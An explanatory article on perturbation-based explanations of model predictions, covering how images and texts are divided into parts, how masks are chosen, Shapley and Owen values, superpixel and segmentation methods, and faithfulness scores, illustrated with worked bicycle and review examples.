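# Choosing which parts of an input to perturb when explaining a model's prediction

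## How removing parts of an input explains a prediction

A perturbation-based explanation accounts for one output of a machine-learning model by altering parts of the input and recording how the output changes. For example, if an image classifier's probability that a photograph shows a bicycle falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when a grey patch covers the bicycle's frame, then the frame contributed to the prediction. In the lecture *Feature importance explanations*, Covert and Lee (2022) compare the procedure to covering parts of a medical scan and watching whether the doctor's diagnosis changes. The procedure usually gives each part of the input a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to the output. The scores form a heatmap on an image and a set of highlighted words on a text.

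The procedure uses only the model's outputs. Gradient-based explanation, the main alternative, traces an output back through the internal connections of a neural network. It takes only one forward and one backward pass, but it requires access to the network's internals. Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021) point out in *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks* that perturbation works on almost any model, whatever its architecture. However, it requires running the model many times.

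In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published an early general removal method for tabular data, which compared a prediction with the average prediction when one feature took other values. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, extended the comparison to all subsets of features and showed that the resulting scores are Shapley values, which game theorists had used since 1953 to divide a payoff among players. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus applied the idea to image networks by covering parts of an image with grey patches. LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) then made feature removal popular. In 2020, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, by Covert, Lundberg and Lee, listed 25 methods that work this way.

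### The five steps

For images and text, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Divide the input into parts. A part is a group of pixels, or of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input), that stays or goes as a whole. In an image a part is a region, in a text a span.
2. Choose the masks. A mask is one choice of which parts to keep and which to replace.
3. Build the masked inputs, putting a replacement value, such as grey pixels, wherever a part is missing.
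4. Run the model on each masked input and record a number from its output, typically the probability of the class under explanation. Each run is one model call, the unit in which to count cost.
5. Compute an attribution for every part from the masks and the recorded numbers.

Two of these decisions, what the parts are and which combinations of them the masks test, limit what the later steps can find. A region that contains half a wheel and a piece of the wall behind it gets a single score, and no later calculation can separate the wheel's effect from the wall's. Step 5 also cannot recover an effect that appears only when two particular parts are missing together, unless a mask removed both.

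These decisions are easy to overlook because descriptions of the methods tend to say little about them. Covert and colleagues classify methods by how they remove features, which model output they analyse and how they summarise each feature's influence. Their scheme takes the features as given and treats the sampling of masks as an approximation. This is reasonable for theory, but someone explaining a prediction about a photograph with limited compute still has to draw the regions and pick the masks. *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (2024) instead varies segmentation, sampling, perturbation and attribution as separate stages of one pipeline, in experiments on three image networks.

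The user must also choose what to put in place of the removed part, since most models cannot accept an image with missing pixels. The simplest fill is a constant, such as zero, grey, or the average colour of the dataset. Blurring keeps the colours plausible but leaves large smooth objects such as mountains partly visible, as Covert and colleagues note. A generative model can fill the gap with new content that fits the surroundings. In text, a special mask token can replace the missing words. Another option is to average the model's output over many different fills, which takes one model call per fill.

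Whatever replacement value is used, a masked input may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs in the model's training data. A fall in the output may then reflect how unusual the input is more than the loss of the part. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, removed random sets of superpixels (connected groups of similar pixels that a rule-based algorithm finds) and recorded how much of the original prediction remained. Changing the replacement value typically moved their measure by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for changing the number of superpixels. An explanation is therefore hard to interpret if its replacement value isn't reported. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the more general claim that "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and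 anyone who publishes a heatmap should also publish its assumptions.

### Why nobody tests every mask

An input with n parts has 2ⁿ masks, since each part is either kept or replaced. Dividing an image into a 7 by 7 grid gives 49 regions and 2⁴⁹ masks, about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. Testing them all at a thousand model calls a second would take nearly 18,000 years, and treating each pixel as a part would give far more masks. Text is also impractical to test exhaustively. The movie reviews in one standard collection average 774 tokens, and a review of that length has about 10²³³ masks if each token is a part.

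Practical procedures test only a small fraction of that space. Removing each of n regions separately takes n + 1 model calls, including one for the intact input, which makes 50 for the 49-region grid. Greedy search builds a set of regions by adding the one that raises the score most at each step. Ranking every region this way takes 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 calls. The number of calls grows quadratically with the number of regions, and *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) gives the same growth as the worst case for its own search.

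Dividing an input into finer parts locates the evidence more precisely but leaves a larger share of the combinations untested. A 2 by 2 grid has only 16 masks, few enough to test them all, but each attribution covers a quarter of the picture. Ivanovs and colleagues therefore say the main challenge for such methods is selecting plausible groups of elements in a reasonable time.

### An example with four regions

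A small case makes the difference between masks concrete. Let an image have four regions: A and B are the two wheels of a bicycle, C is the frame, and D is the wall behind it. The model's score for "bicycle" depends on which regions remain:

| Regions kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none of A, B and C | 0.1 |
| A, B or both, without C | 0.2 |
| C alone | 0.3 |
| C with A, B or both | 0.9 |

Whether D is kept or replaced makes no difference to any score in the table. The model identifies a bicycle by its frame and at least one wheel.

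Removing only A from the full image leaves the score at 0.9 because B is still there, and removing only B leaves it at 0.9 because A is still there. Removing only C lowers the score by 0.7, and removing only D does not change it. The attributions are therefore 0, 0, 0.7 and 0, which makes the wheels look as irrelevant as the wall. Yet removing both wheels would cut the score from 0.9 to 0.3. Each wheel can substitute for the other, so a set of masks that never removes both cannot show that either one matters.

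Štrumbelj and Kononenko make the same objection using the expression (1 OR 1), which evaluates to 1. Hiding either value alone leaves the result unchanged, so removing one value at a time wrongly suggests that neither contributed to it. This kind of redundancy is common in real inputs. For example, a photograph may show several parts of the same animal, and a reviewer may repeat a verdict in different words.

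Adding each region on its own to an empty image does not solve the problem. The score rises by 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B, 0.2 for C and 0 for D. These gains do separate the wheels from the wall, but they add up to only 0.4, while the full image scores 0.8 above the empty one. The remaining 0.4 arises only when a wheel and the frame appear together, so adding a single region cannot reveal it.

### The Shapley value

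The Shapley value of a part is its average added contribution over all orders in which the parts could be added. Write N for the set of all n parts, and v(S) for the model's output when only the parts in the set S remain and replacement values fill the rest. The Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and s is the number of parts in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

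In the example, D adds nothing to any set, so its value is 0, and the other values can be worked out from the six orders of A, B and C. Region A comes first in two orders and adds 0.1 each time. In one order it follows C and precedes B, and adds 0.6 by raising the output from 0.3 to 0.9. In the remaining three it follows B and adds nothing. Its average is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.6) / 6 = 0.133, and B has the same average by symmetry. C adds 0.2 in the two orders where it comes first and 0.7 in the four where it follows at least one wheel, so its average is 0.533.

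| Region | Drop when removed from the full image | Gain when added to the empty image | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.133 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.133 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.533 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley values sum to 0.8, the difference between the model's outputs for the full image and the empty one. The efficiency axiom requires this equality, and the Shapley value is the only attribution method that satisfies both it and three other axioms. Symmetry requires equal scores for parts with identical effects, and the dummy axiom requires a score of 0 for a part that never changes the output. Additivity requires that a part's score for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model.

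Štrumbelj and Kononenko also explain these contributions in terms of interactions. Each set of parts has an interaction, which is whatever its members produce together beyond what the smaller sets within it already account for. Each interaction is divided equally among the parts involved. In the bicycle example, A alone contributes 0.1, and A and C have an interaction of 0.5. A and B have an interaction of −0.1 because the second wheel is redundant, and all three regions together have one of −0.5 for the same reason. A's share is 0.1 + 0.5/2 − 0.1/2 − 0.5/3, again 0.133. For (1 OR 1), the calculation gives each value a contribution of 1/8. These add up to 1/4, the difference between the certain answer of 1 and the 3/4 chance of a 1 when both values are unknown.

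The Shapley formula needs v(S) for every S, so an exact calculation on a 7 by 7 grid would again require all 2⁴⁹ masks. In practice, people estimate the values from a sample of masks. The values also depend on how the image is divided. If the two wheels are merged into one region, their Shapley value rises from a combined 0.267 to 0.35 and the frame's becomes 0.45, even though the model and the image are the same. With this division, removing one region at a time would also work tolerably well, with drops of 0.6 for the wheels and 0.7 for the frame, because both redundant wheels are removed together.

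### Scores for judging an explanation

Most experiments try to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on, rather than how sensible it looks to a person. The usual tests also remove parts of the input. If the attributions are right, removing the highest-scoring parts should damage the prediction quickly.

Let Tₖ be the k parts with the highest attributions, and let R be a set of parts that an explanation identifies as decisive. Five scores appear repeatedly in the literature.

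| Score | Formula | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | mean of v(N without Tₖ) for k = 0 to n | lower |
| Insertion | mean of v(Tₖ) for k = 0 to n | higher |
| Symmetric relevance gain | insertion − deletion | higher |
| Comprehensiveness | v(N) − v(N without R) | higher |
| Sufficiency | v(N) − v(R) | lower |

Deletion and insertion come from *RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image models with random masks. Both scores are the area under a curve of the model's output against the fraction of the image removed (deletion) or added to an empty image (insertion). According to *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), a fast drop and a steep curve mean that the top-ranked pixels "are indeed important to the model". Deletion is also called pixel flipping, as in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025). Papers normalise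 the area in slightly different ways, which changes the numbers but not how each score ranks explanations.

On the bicycle, the Shapley values rank the regions C, A, B, D, with the tie between the wheels going to A. Removing the regions in that order produces outputs of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for a deletion score of 0.30. Adding them in that order produces 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, for an insertion score of 0.62. No other order does better on either score. The one-at-a-time attributions put C first and leave A, B and D tied, so the ranking could also be C, D, A, B. With that ranking, the deletion score hardly changes, at 0.32, but the insertion score falls to 0.50, so in this case only the insertion score reveals the mistake of ranking the wall, D, above the wheels. A random order averages 0.475 on both scores.

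Blücher and colleagues proposed the symmetric relevance gain to measure both ends of the ranking. They defined it as the area when the least important parts are removed first, minus the area when the most important parts are removed first. Keeping the k highest-ranked of n parts is the same as removing the n − k lowest-ranked. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses this identity to define insertion, so the symmetric relevance gain equals insertion minus deletion if both use the same replacement value. The gain is zero on average for a random explanation. For the bicycle, it is 0.32 with the Shapley ranking and 0.18 with the unlucky one-at-a-time ranking.

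In their own benchmark, with a standard image network and 25 superpixels per image, Shapley values scored 0.47 for faithfulness. Removing one superpixel at a time scored 0.33, and adding one at a time to an empty image scored 0.25. The explanations and the test used the same fill here, which favors removal-based methods, but Shapley values still scored 0.40 with a mismatched fill. Testing combinations of superpixels therefore improved faithfulness on real images too. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network once, scored 0.35, slightly above one-at-a-time removal, with a small fraction of the computation.

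Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the spans an explanation selects are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those spans are kept. Despite its name, the sufficiency score is near zero when the spans are fully sufficient. Either score is negative when the model becomes more confident on the shortened text. For methods that score every token, *ERASER* averages the results from selecting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

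The bicycle example shows why comprehensiveness and sufficiency should be used together. Comprehensiveness is 0.7 whether the selection is the frame alone or the frame and one wheel, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Sufficiency does, because the frame alone leaves a shortfall of 0.6, while the frame and one wheel leave none.

DeYoung and colleagues also found that explanations that agree better with people's judgments can be less faithful to the model. On movie reviews, a classifier's attention weights (the internal weights with which it combines information from different tokens) matched the human-marked passages better than LIME's attributions did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of agreement where higher is better. But LIME had the higher comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129, with 0.058 for random scores. A reader judging by eye would probably have preferred the attention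 weights. The removal scores also have weaknesses, notably that they depend on the replacement value and the out-of-distribution inputs it creates.

### Four approaches to the choice

Random sampling draws masks at random, then computes attributions from the model's outputs. LIME and KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, fit a simple, usually linear surrogate model and use its weights as attributions. The method in *RISE* averages the outputs over the masks that keep a part, according to the derivation in *Explaining by Removing* (2020).

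Systematic search uses a rule to choose which masks to try, such as sliding a patch across the image, greedy search or numerical optimisation. Meaningful Perturbation uses numerical optimisation, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes it as a search for a small occluding pattern that lowers the output as much as possible.

Learned selection trains a second network, called a selector, to output a mask for a new input. Most of the computation therefore happens during training rather than when explaining each input.

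Semantically guided division splits an input into meaningful parts. An image is divided into semantic segments, which are regions meant to match objects or their parts, and a text is divided into phrases or sentences. This method determines the parts but not which combinations of them to test, so it can be used with any of the other approaches.

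## Dividing an image into parts

The simplest way to divide an image is to lay a square grid over it. Other methods divide it by colour, by the objects recognised in it, or by outlines a person draws around the parts that matter.

### How the division changes the attributions

When the bicycle's two wheels form a single region, only two orders matter for its Shapley value, since the wall adds nothing. If the wheels come first, they raise the score from 0.1 to 0.2, and the frame then raises it to 0.9. If the frame comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, and the wheels then raise it to 0.9. The wheels therefore add 0.1 or 0.6, an average of 0.35, compared with a combined 0.267 when each wheel is its own region. The frame adds 0.7 or 0.2, an average of 0.45, compared with 0.533 when the wheels are separate.

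The frame's value falls because it produces the large gain of 0.7 only when it follows a wheel. That happens in four of the six orders when the wheels are separate, but in only one of two when they form a single region. Both results are correct Shapley values for their respective sets of regions.

Removing a small region can leave the score unchanged when neighbouring regions carry the same information. Suppose the division keeps the bicycle's wheels as separate regions but cuts the frame into two halves, and the model recognises the frame from either half. Removing any single region from the full image now leaves the score at 0.9, so one-at-a-time removal gives every part of the bicycle an attribution of 0. Shapley values are less affected, giving 0.225 to each half of the frame and 0.175 to each wheel. But the frame's total still drops from 0.533 to 0.45 and the wheels' total rises from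 0.267 to 0.35, although the wheel regions have not changed.

Large regions mix evidence with background. If wheel A and the wall share a region, a heatmap colours both with the wheel's value of 0.133. The best region size depends on how much of the image the model's evidence covers, which the user is usually trying to find out.

### Square grids

A grid is defined by its number of rows and columns. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, a 7 by 7 grid gives cells 32 pixels wide. Anyone can reproduce the division from those two numbers, and it is the same for every image. All cells have the same area, so a cell can't get a high attribution just because it is larger than the others. Using a grid also requires no assumptions about what the objects are.

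Grid lines don't follow the edges of objects, so a wheel may be split across four cells that each also contain some of the wall behind it. Grids are still a serious option, and *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* tests them alongside SLIC superpixels.

### Superpixels

Superpixel algorithms assume that neighbouring pixels of similar colour belong to the same thing. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) describes four of these algorithms. SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) represents each pixel by five numbers, three for colour and two for position.

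1. Place k centres on a regular grid with a spacing of S = √(N/k) pixels, where N is the number of pixels and k is the desired number of superpixels.
2. Move each centre to the spot in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood where the colour changes least, so that it doesn't sit on an edge.
3. Assign each pixel to the nearest centre, considering only centres whose surrounding window of 2S by 2S pixels contains it.
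4. Move each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the centres hardly move, then attach any disconnected pixels to a nearby superpixel.

The distance in step 3 is

D = √( d_c² + (d_s / S)² m² ),

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels and m is the compactness. The user has to set k and m. With k = 49 on a 224 by 224 image, S is 32 and the centres start in the cells of the 7 by 7 grid.

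A low m produces superpixels that follow the image's colours, while a high m produces something close to a grid. Suppose a pixel is 16 pixels from centre P with a colour difference of 20, and 24 pixels from centre Q with a colour difference of 2. With m = 10, the combined distances are 20.6 to P and 7.8 to Q, so the pixel joins Q, which is closer in colour. With m = 100, they are 53.9 and 75.0, so it joins P, which is closer in position.

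Quickshift, LIME's default for images, links each pixel to the nearest one in a denser area of colour and position, and the linked pixels form a superpixel. Its kernel size and maximum distance affect the number of superpixels only indirectly. Felzenszwalb's algorithm starts with every pixel on its own and joins neighbours when the differences between them are small compared with the differences to other segments. It has settings for scale and minimum segment size but not for the number of segments, and the segments vary widely in size and shape. Compact Watershed treats colour changes as hills and floods the landscape from a chosen number of markers. A compactness setting keeps the resulting segments even.

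Schallner and colleagues compared the four superpixel methods in LIME on a network that detects malaria parasites in images of blood cells. They chose 100 images of infected cells, each with one visible sign of malaria, and the network classified 85 of them correctly. For those 85, they used the Jaccard coefficient, the shared area divided by the combined area, to measure the overlap between LIME's top superpixel and the area a person had marked as relevant.

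| Method | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.523 | 0.215 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.856 | 0.183 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.888 | 0.055 |
| SLIC | 0.964 | 0.012 |
| Compact Watershed | 0.979 | 0.006 |

Tuning Quickshift raised its score by 0.365, while the remaining gap to the best method was 0.090. Keeping the default settings may therefore lower the score more than choosing the second-best algorithm. However, Schallner and colleagues tuned the settings to maximise the same overlap that they reported. The overlap also measures agreement with a person, so it doesn't show which explanation was more faithful to the network. Schallner and colleagues expect a different ranking on other data, since small, even superpixels suit a small parasite but may work poorly for large, uneven features.

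### When superpixels do not fit the content

Colour reveals little about the structure of a scanned page, where nearly everything is black or white. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a standard image network on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, and explained its predictions with LIME. They tested invoices, budgets and forms, which the network often confuses. They divided the pages using superpixels, a 4 by 4 grid, and the boxes that text-recognition (OCR) software draws around pieces of text. Some divisions combined the text boxes with a grid over the rest of the page. Consistency is the rank correlation between repeated runs of LIME, where 1 means that every run ranks the regions identically.

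| Division | Consistency | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, 10 by 10 grid elsewhere | 0.763 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes, 30 by 10 grid elsewhere | 0.615 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

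The text boxes beat both superpixel methods on all three scores. A 4 by 4 grid also beat them on consistency and insertion but did worse on deletion. (The paper's discussion gives the grid's deletion score as 0.389, but SLIC is better either way.) The number of regions partly explains these results. LIME estimates one weight per region, so it needs fewer masks for 16 regions than for a hundred. Consistency falls steadily as the grid around the text boxes gets finer.

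The result for text boxes also needs caution, because their lead may come partly from an easier test. When the rest of the page became a single extra region, insertion fell from 0.764 to 0.179, although the boxes were the same. This is probably because "text boxes only" never masks the space between the boxes, so its insertion curve would start from a page with its background intact, while the other curves start from a completely black one.

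Telnoff and colleagues also looked for a known shortcut. Many RVL-CDIP documents carry identification codes that reveal their category, and earlier studies found that networks rely on these codes and lose accuracy when the codes are covered. The text-box explanation ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. SLIC placed it among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39, and in one case it ranked 71st. Some superpixels merged the small code with the blank paper around it, as in the region that contained a wheel and the wall. The comparison included only documents where the text boxes had found the code, so it would not reveal cases where only SLIC found it. Still, a user who looked only at the top five SLIC regions would have missed the shortcut in two-thirds of those documents.

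### Hierarchical divisions

A hierarchical division arranges regions in a tree. The whole image is at the top, and each region splits into smaller ones, so the user doesn't have to fix one size in advance. SHAP's image explainer halves rectangles along their longer side. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, argue that halving needs too many cuts to reach an object, while ordinary superpixels offer no way to refine a bad segmentation. Their method builds the tree from the bottom up. Each pixel starts as its own region, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest

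distance = (squared colour range) × area × √perimeter,

all measured on the merged region. The colour range is the gap between the highest and lowest values in each colour channel, squared and summed over the channels. Similar pixels merge first, and the area factor discourages a few regions from absorbing everything early. An evenly coloured object therefore tends to separate from its background within a few splits from the top.

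Both methods compute Owen values, which adapt the Shapley value to a tree by averaging only over orders in which the members of each group stay together. If the tree first separates the bicycle from the wall, then the wheels from the frame, then one wheel from the other, the wheels together get 0.35 and the frame gets 0.45, the same as when the wheels were a single region. Each wheel gets half of the 0.35. Splitting a region therefore no longer shifts credit to neighbouring regions, because the parts share the region's original value.

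A bad tree can still distort the result. Suppose the first cut runs down the middle of the picture, with wheel A and the wall on the left, and wheel B and the frame on the right. The Owen values are then 0.05 for A, 0.175 for B and 0.575 for the frame. The two wheels have the same effect on the model's output, but B scores more than three times as high because it is in the same half as the frame.

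Expanding the whole tree to depth d takes on the order of 4ᵈ model calls. Dividing a 224 by 224 image into patches of 7 by 7 pixels takes ten halvings, and so about a million calls. In practice the algorithm has a fixed budget of calls and always splits the region with the highest total value next. Rashid and colleagues tested budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000. They report that the colour-based tree located objects with fewer calls than halving, and that the 20 people in their user study preferred its explanations.

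*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) starts from objects instead, with a car and its background at the top level and smaller parts below. When scoring a feature, the method keeps or removes the other groups whole, so it needs fewer evaluations. For 50 features in a three-level tree, the paper reports 2¹² = 4,096 evaluations, whereas exact Shapley values involve 2⁴⁹ subsets.

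### Semantic segments

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023, is a network that outlines objects in a picture without training on their categories. It can segment an object marked by a point or a box, or segment everything it finds. Its segments overlap because it may outline both a car and the car's door, so an explanation method has to turn them into regions that don't overlap.

DSEG-LIME, which Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) present in *Beyond Pixels*, uses SAM to divide the image into segments for LIME. It prompts SAM with a grid of 32 by 32 points, discards segments smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, with parts below the objects that contain them. It then assigns any leftover area to the nearest segment and runs LIME on the top level of the tree. The user has to choose the density of the points, SAM's threshold for accepting a segment, the minimum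 segment size, how much overlap makes one segment part of another, and how many levels to use.

Knab and colleagues compared this with the four superpixel methods on 100 images, giving all of them a similar number of regions (about 21 on average) and 256 masks per image. An explanation consisted of up to three top regions. They counted how often the network kept its prediction when only the explanation remained, and how often removing the explanation changed the prediction. Higher is better in both cases. With plain LIME, the results on four networks were:

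| Network | Prediction kept: SAM | Prediction kept: SLIC | Prediction changed: SAM | Prediction changed: SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 77 | 74 | 72 | 39 |
| ResNet-101 | 48 | 42 | 56 | 40 |
| ViT-384 | 37 | 27 | 82 | 74 |
| ConvNext | 46 | 43 | 67 | 64 |

SAM's segments did better throughout, but their margin in the removal test shrank from 33 images on the first network to 3 on the last. SLIC did better on a related measure, the area under the confidence curve when regions are removed one after another in order of importance. On EfficientNetB4, this was 0.81 for SLIC and 1.12 for SAM, where lower is better. With three modified versions of LIME, SAM's score fell to between 0.44 and 0.50 while SLIC's hardly changed, so the ranking depended on the version of LIME used. SAM also took longer, at 28.5 seconds per image against 16.1 for SLIC.

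A smaller test on 50 images used SAM 2, the successor to SAM. With plain LIME, removing the explanation changed 34 predictions for SAM 2 and 21 for SLIC, while keeping only the explanation preserved 39 predictions for SAM 2 and 37 for SLIC. The confidence curve again favoured SLIC with plain LIME, by 0.68 to 0.98, but favoured SAM 2 with the other versions of LIME. Knab and colleagues say that SAM 2 improves on SAM in most measures, but their tabulated results compare it with SLIC rather than with SAM.

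Explain Any Concept, by Sun and colleagues (2023), computes Shapley values over SAM's regions. To save time, it computes them on a lightweight stand-in for the classifier, which is valid for only one image (*A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond*, 2023). In Knab and colleagues' comparison on 50 images with a ResNet, keeping only the parts of the image in its explanation preserved 35 predictions, and removing them changed 38, compared with 20 and 27 for DSEG-LIME. Explain Any Concept also gave smaller explanations. Since both methods take their regions from SAM, most of this difference probably comes from how they use the masks. However, Explain Any Concept took 326.7 seconds per image, while DSEG-LIME took 8.0. It also needs access to the classifier's internals, so it does not work on every model.

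*LCE* (2024), a method for ultrasound images, also computes Shapley values over segments but does not use the stand-in, which could make the explanation less faithful. With few enough segments, it can run the original classifier on every combination. The replacement value still caused a problem. Benign tumours look like dark patches on ultrasound, and the classifier gave an entirely black image a 96% probability of being benign. Covering a segment in black therefore added evidence for a benign tumour, which made the Shapley values unfaithful however accurately the segments were outlined.

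SAM can also fail to divide an image at all. On a photograph of a hermit crab against sand, it returned the whole image as one segment, leaving no separate parts to compare. SLIC still divided the photograph into regions, so LIME could highlight part of the crab.

### Regions drawn by hand

When no algorithm finds the right boundary, a person can draw it. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets the user outline an area or upload a ready-made mask, such as a radiologist's marking of a lesion. It then divides the inside and the outside separately into superpixels. The user chooses how many go on each side, so a small lesion can have many regions and a plain background only a few. The tool suits objects that are partly covered or blend into their surroundings.

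The LIMEcraft paper tests stability by adding noise to ten images of handwritten digits and comparing the explanations before and after. With strong noise, the explanations changed less when the user had outlined the digit than when the algorithm divided the whole image. With little or no noise, the two approaches gave similar results. Part of the gain follows from the test's design, because the hand-drawn outline stayed fixed while the noise disturbed the automatic boundaries. In a user study, 20 participants rated LIMEcraft above LIME on every question, most clearly on how well the boundaries were placed, though they disagreed on whether they would use it in future.

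Hryniewska and colleagues also name the main risk, which is that people don't mark what they fail to notice. Someone checking whether a classifier uses a lesion will outline the lesion but may leave a ruler or label at the edge of the picture inside one large background region.

### Segments that match human objects

The main objection to semantic segments is that they can make an explanation look better than it is. The sharp outline around a dog comes from the segmentation model, but the classifier being explained may have used only an ear, the texture of the fur or the grass behind the dog.

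When a segment covers a whole object, the explanation doesn't show which parts of the object the classifier uses. If SAM outlines the entire bicycle, the bicycle's Shapley value is 0.8 and the wall's is 0. A second classifier that ignores the wheels and gives 0.9 whenever the frame is visible and 0.1 otherwise would get the same explanation, and so would one that recognised only the maker's logo on the frame.

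Removal tests do not expose the problem either, because removing a whole object also removes whichever fragment the classifier relied on, and keeping the object keeps that fragment. The classifier may therefore use only a small part of each object, even though SAM's segments did well in the removal test. People's ratings help even less. In Knab and colleagues' user study, 87 participants rated SAM's explanations 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for the best superpixel method. But they were judging how well the highlighted area explained the predicted label, and could not know what the network had used. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may not match how the model works.

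*VALE* (Natarajan and Nambiar, 2024) takes the substitution furthest. It uses SHAP to find the point in the image with the highest attribution, SAM to outline the object around that point, and a language model to describe the object. If the point lies on a watermark across a ship, the user may well see a picture and description of the ship rather than the watermark.

An object's score can also include evidence from the background. DSEG-LIME assigns unsegmented areas to the nearest segment, so a patch of snow beside a husky may count as part of the husky. A greedy search over ready-made regions can't separate things that a region already combines. Masks derived from the classifier's activations would at least base the boundaries on the model.

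Meaningful regions can still be useful. The text boxes in the document study were meaningful units, and they exposed a shortcut because the identification code had its own box. Problems arise when the decisive evidence is smaller than a segment or spread across several.

The usual response to coarse segments is to split the important ones further. DSEG-LIME has an optional second round that replaces the top-scoring objects with their parts and runs LIME again. Knab and colleagues demonstrate this on a photograph of a horse-zebra cross, which the network labelled a zebra. The first round highlighted the whole animal, which did not indicate why the network labelled it a zebra rather than a horse. The second round narrowed the explanation to areas with zebra-like patterns.

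Across all 100 images, though, the second round made the scores worse. With plain LIME, removing the explanation changed 45 predictions instead of 72, and keeping only the explanation preserved 63 instead of 77. The time per image rose from 28.5 to 47.6 seconds. Lower scores are expected if the network uses evidence from several parts of an object and the finer explanation shows only a few of them, so the scores do not prove that the finer explanation was less accurate. Still, the extra detail has little support beyond individual examples.

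Splitting also depends on which parts the tree contains. SAM found no parts in a banana, so both rounds gave the same explanation. A colour-based tree can go down to single pixels, but the budget limits which regions the algorithm can split. Since the algorithm splits the region with the highest total value, it may never split one whose halves cancel out, with one half supporting the prediction and the other counting equally against it.

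For object detectors, *D-CRISP* (Andres and Del Ser, 2025) combines masks made of superpixels with random masks whose edges ignore the superpixels, so parts of the same superpixel can receive different scores. The user sets the proportion of each kind of mask. Andres and Del Ser report more faithful explanations than with random masks alone, and results at least comparable to those of methods that use only segments.

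Neither remedy can separate texture from shape, because removing a region removes both. Separating them requires changing one property and leaving the rest in place, which LIMEcraft allows. In one test, changing only the colour of a skin lesion shifted the classifier's prediction from a mole, with 55% probability, to a benign keratosis, with 99.8%.

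## Dividing a text into parts

Unlike an image, text already has marked divisions. Spaces separate words, punctuation ends sentences and line breaks separate paragraphs, so the user mostly has to choose which of these units to perturb. The choice affects the attributions because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it.

### From tokens to documents

The smallest practical part is the token. A language model may split "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", and removing "un" leaves a word with the opposite meaning. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) notes that tokens can be too fine a unit, and uses words, phrases, sentences and paragraphs instead.

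*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan et al., 2025) uses sentences as a practical compromise, because tokens create too many combinations and paragraphs can hide which statement mattered. Whole documents suit systems that search a collection and paste the results into the prompt, if the user only wants to know which source to check.

Methods that score individual tokens must combine those scores to explain a sentence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the token scores within each sentence. A perturbation method can remove the whole sentence instead, which also captures effects that no token has on its own.

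### Why single words mislead

For example, a classifier might judge whether "not a bad film" is a positive review. The scores below are invented, and keeping or removing "a" and "film" does not change them.

| Words kept | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|
| neither "not" nor "bad" | 0.5 |
| "not" without "bad" | 0.4 |
| "bad" without "not" | 0.1 |
| both | 0.8 |

Removing "not" from the full text lowers the score by 0.7, and removing "bad" lowers it by 0.4. A heatmap of these attributions would mark "bad" as evidence for a positive review. However, adding "bad" to an empty text also lowers the score by 0.4, which makes the word look like strong evidence against a positive review. The Shapley value averages the two effects for each word and gives 0.3 to "not" and 0 to "bad", so "bad" looks as irrelevant as "film".

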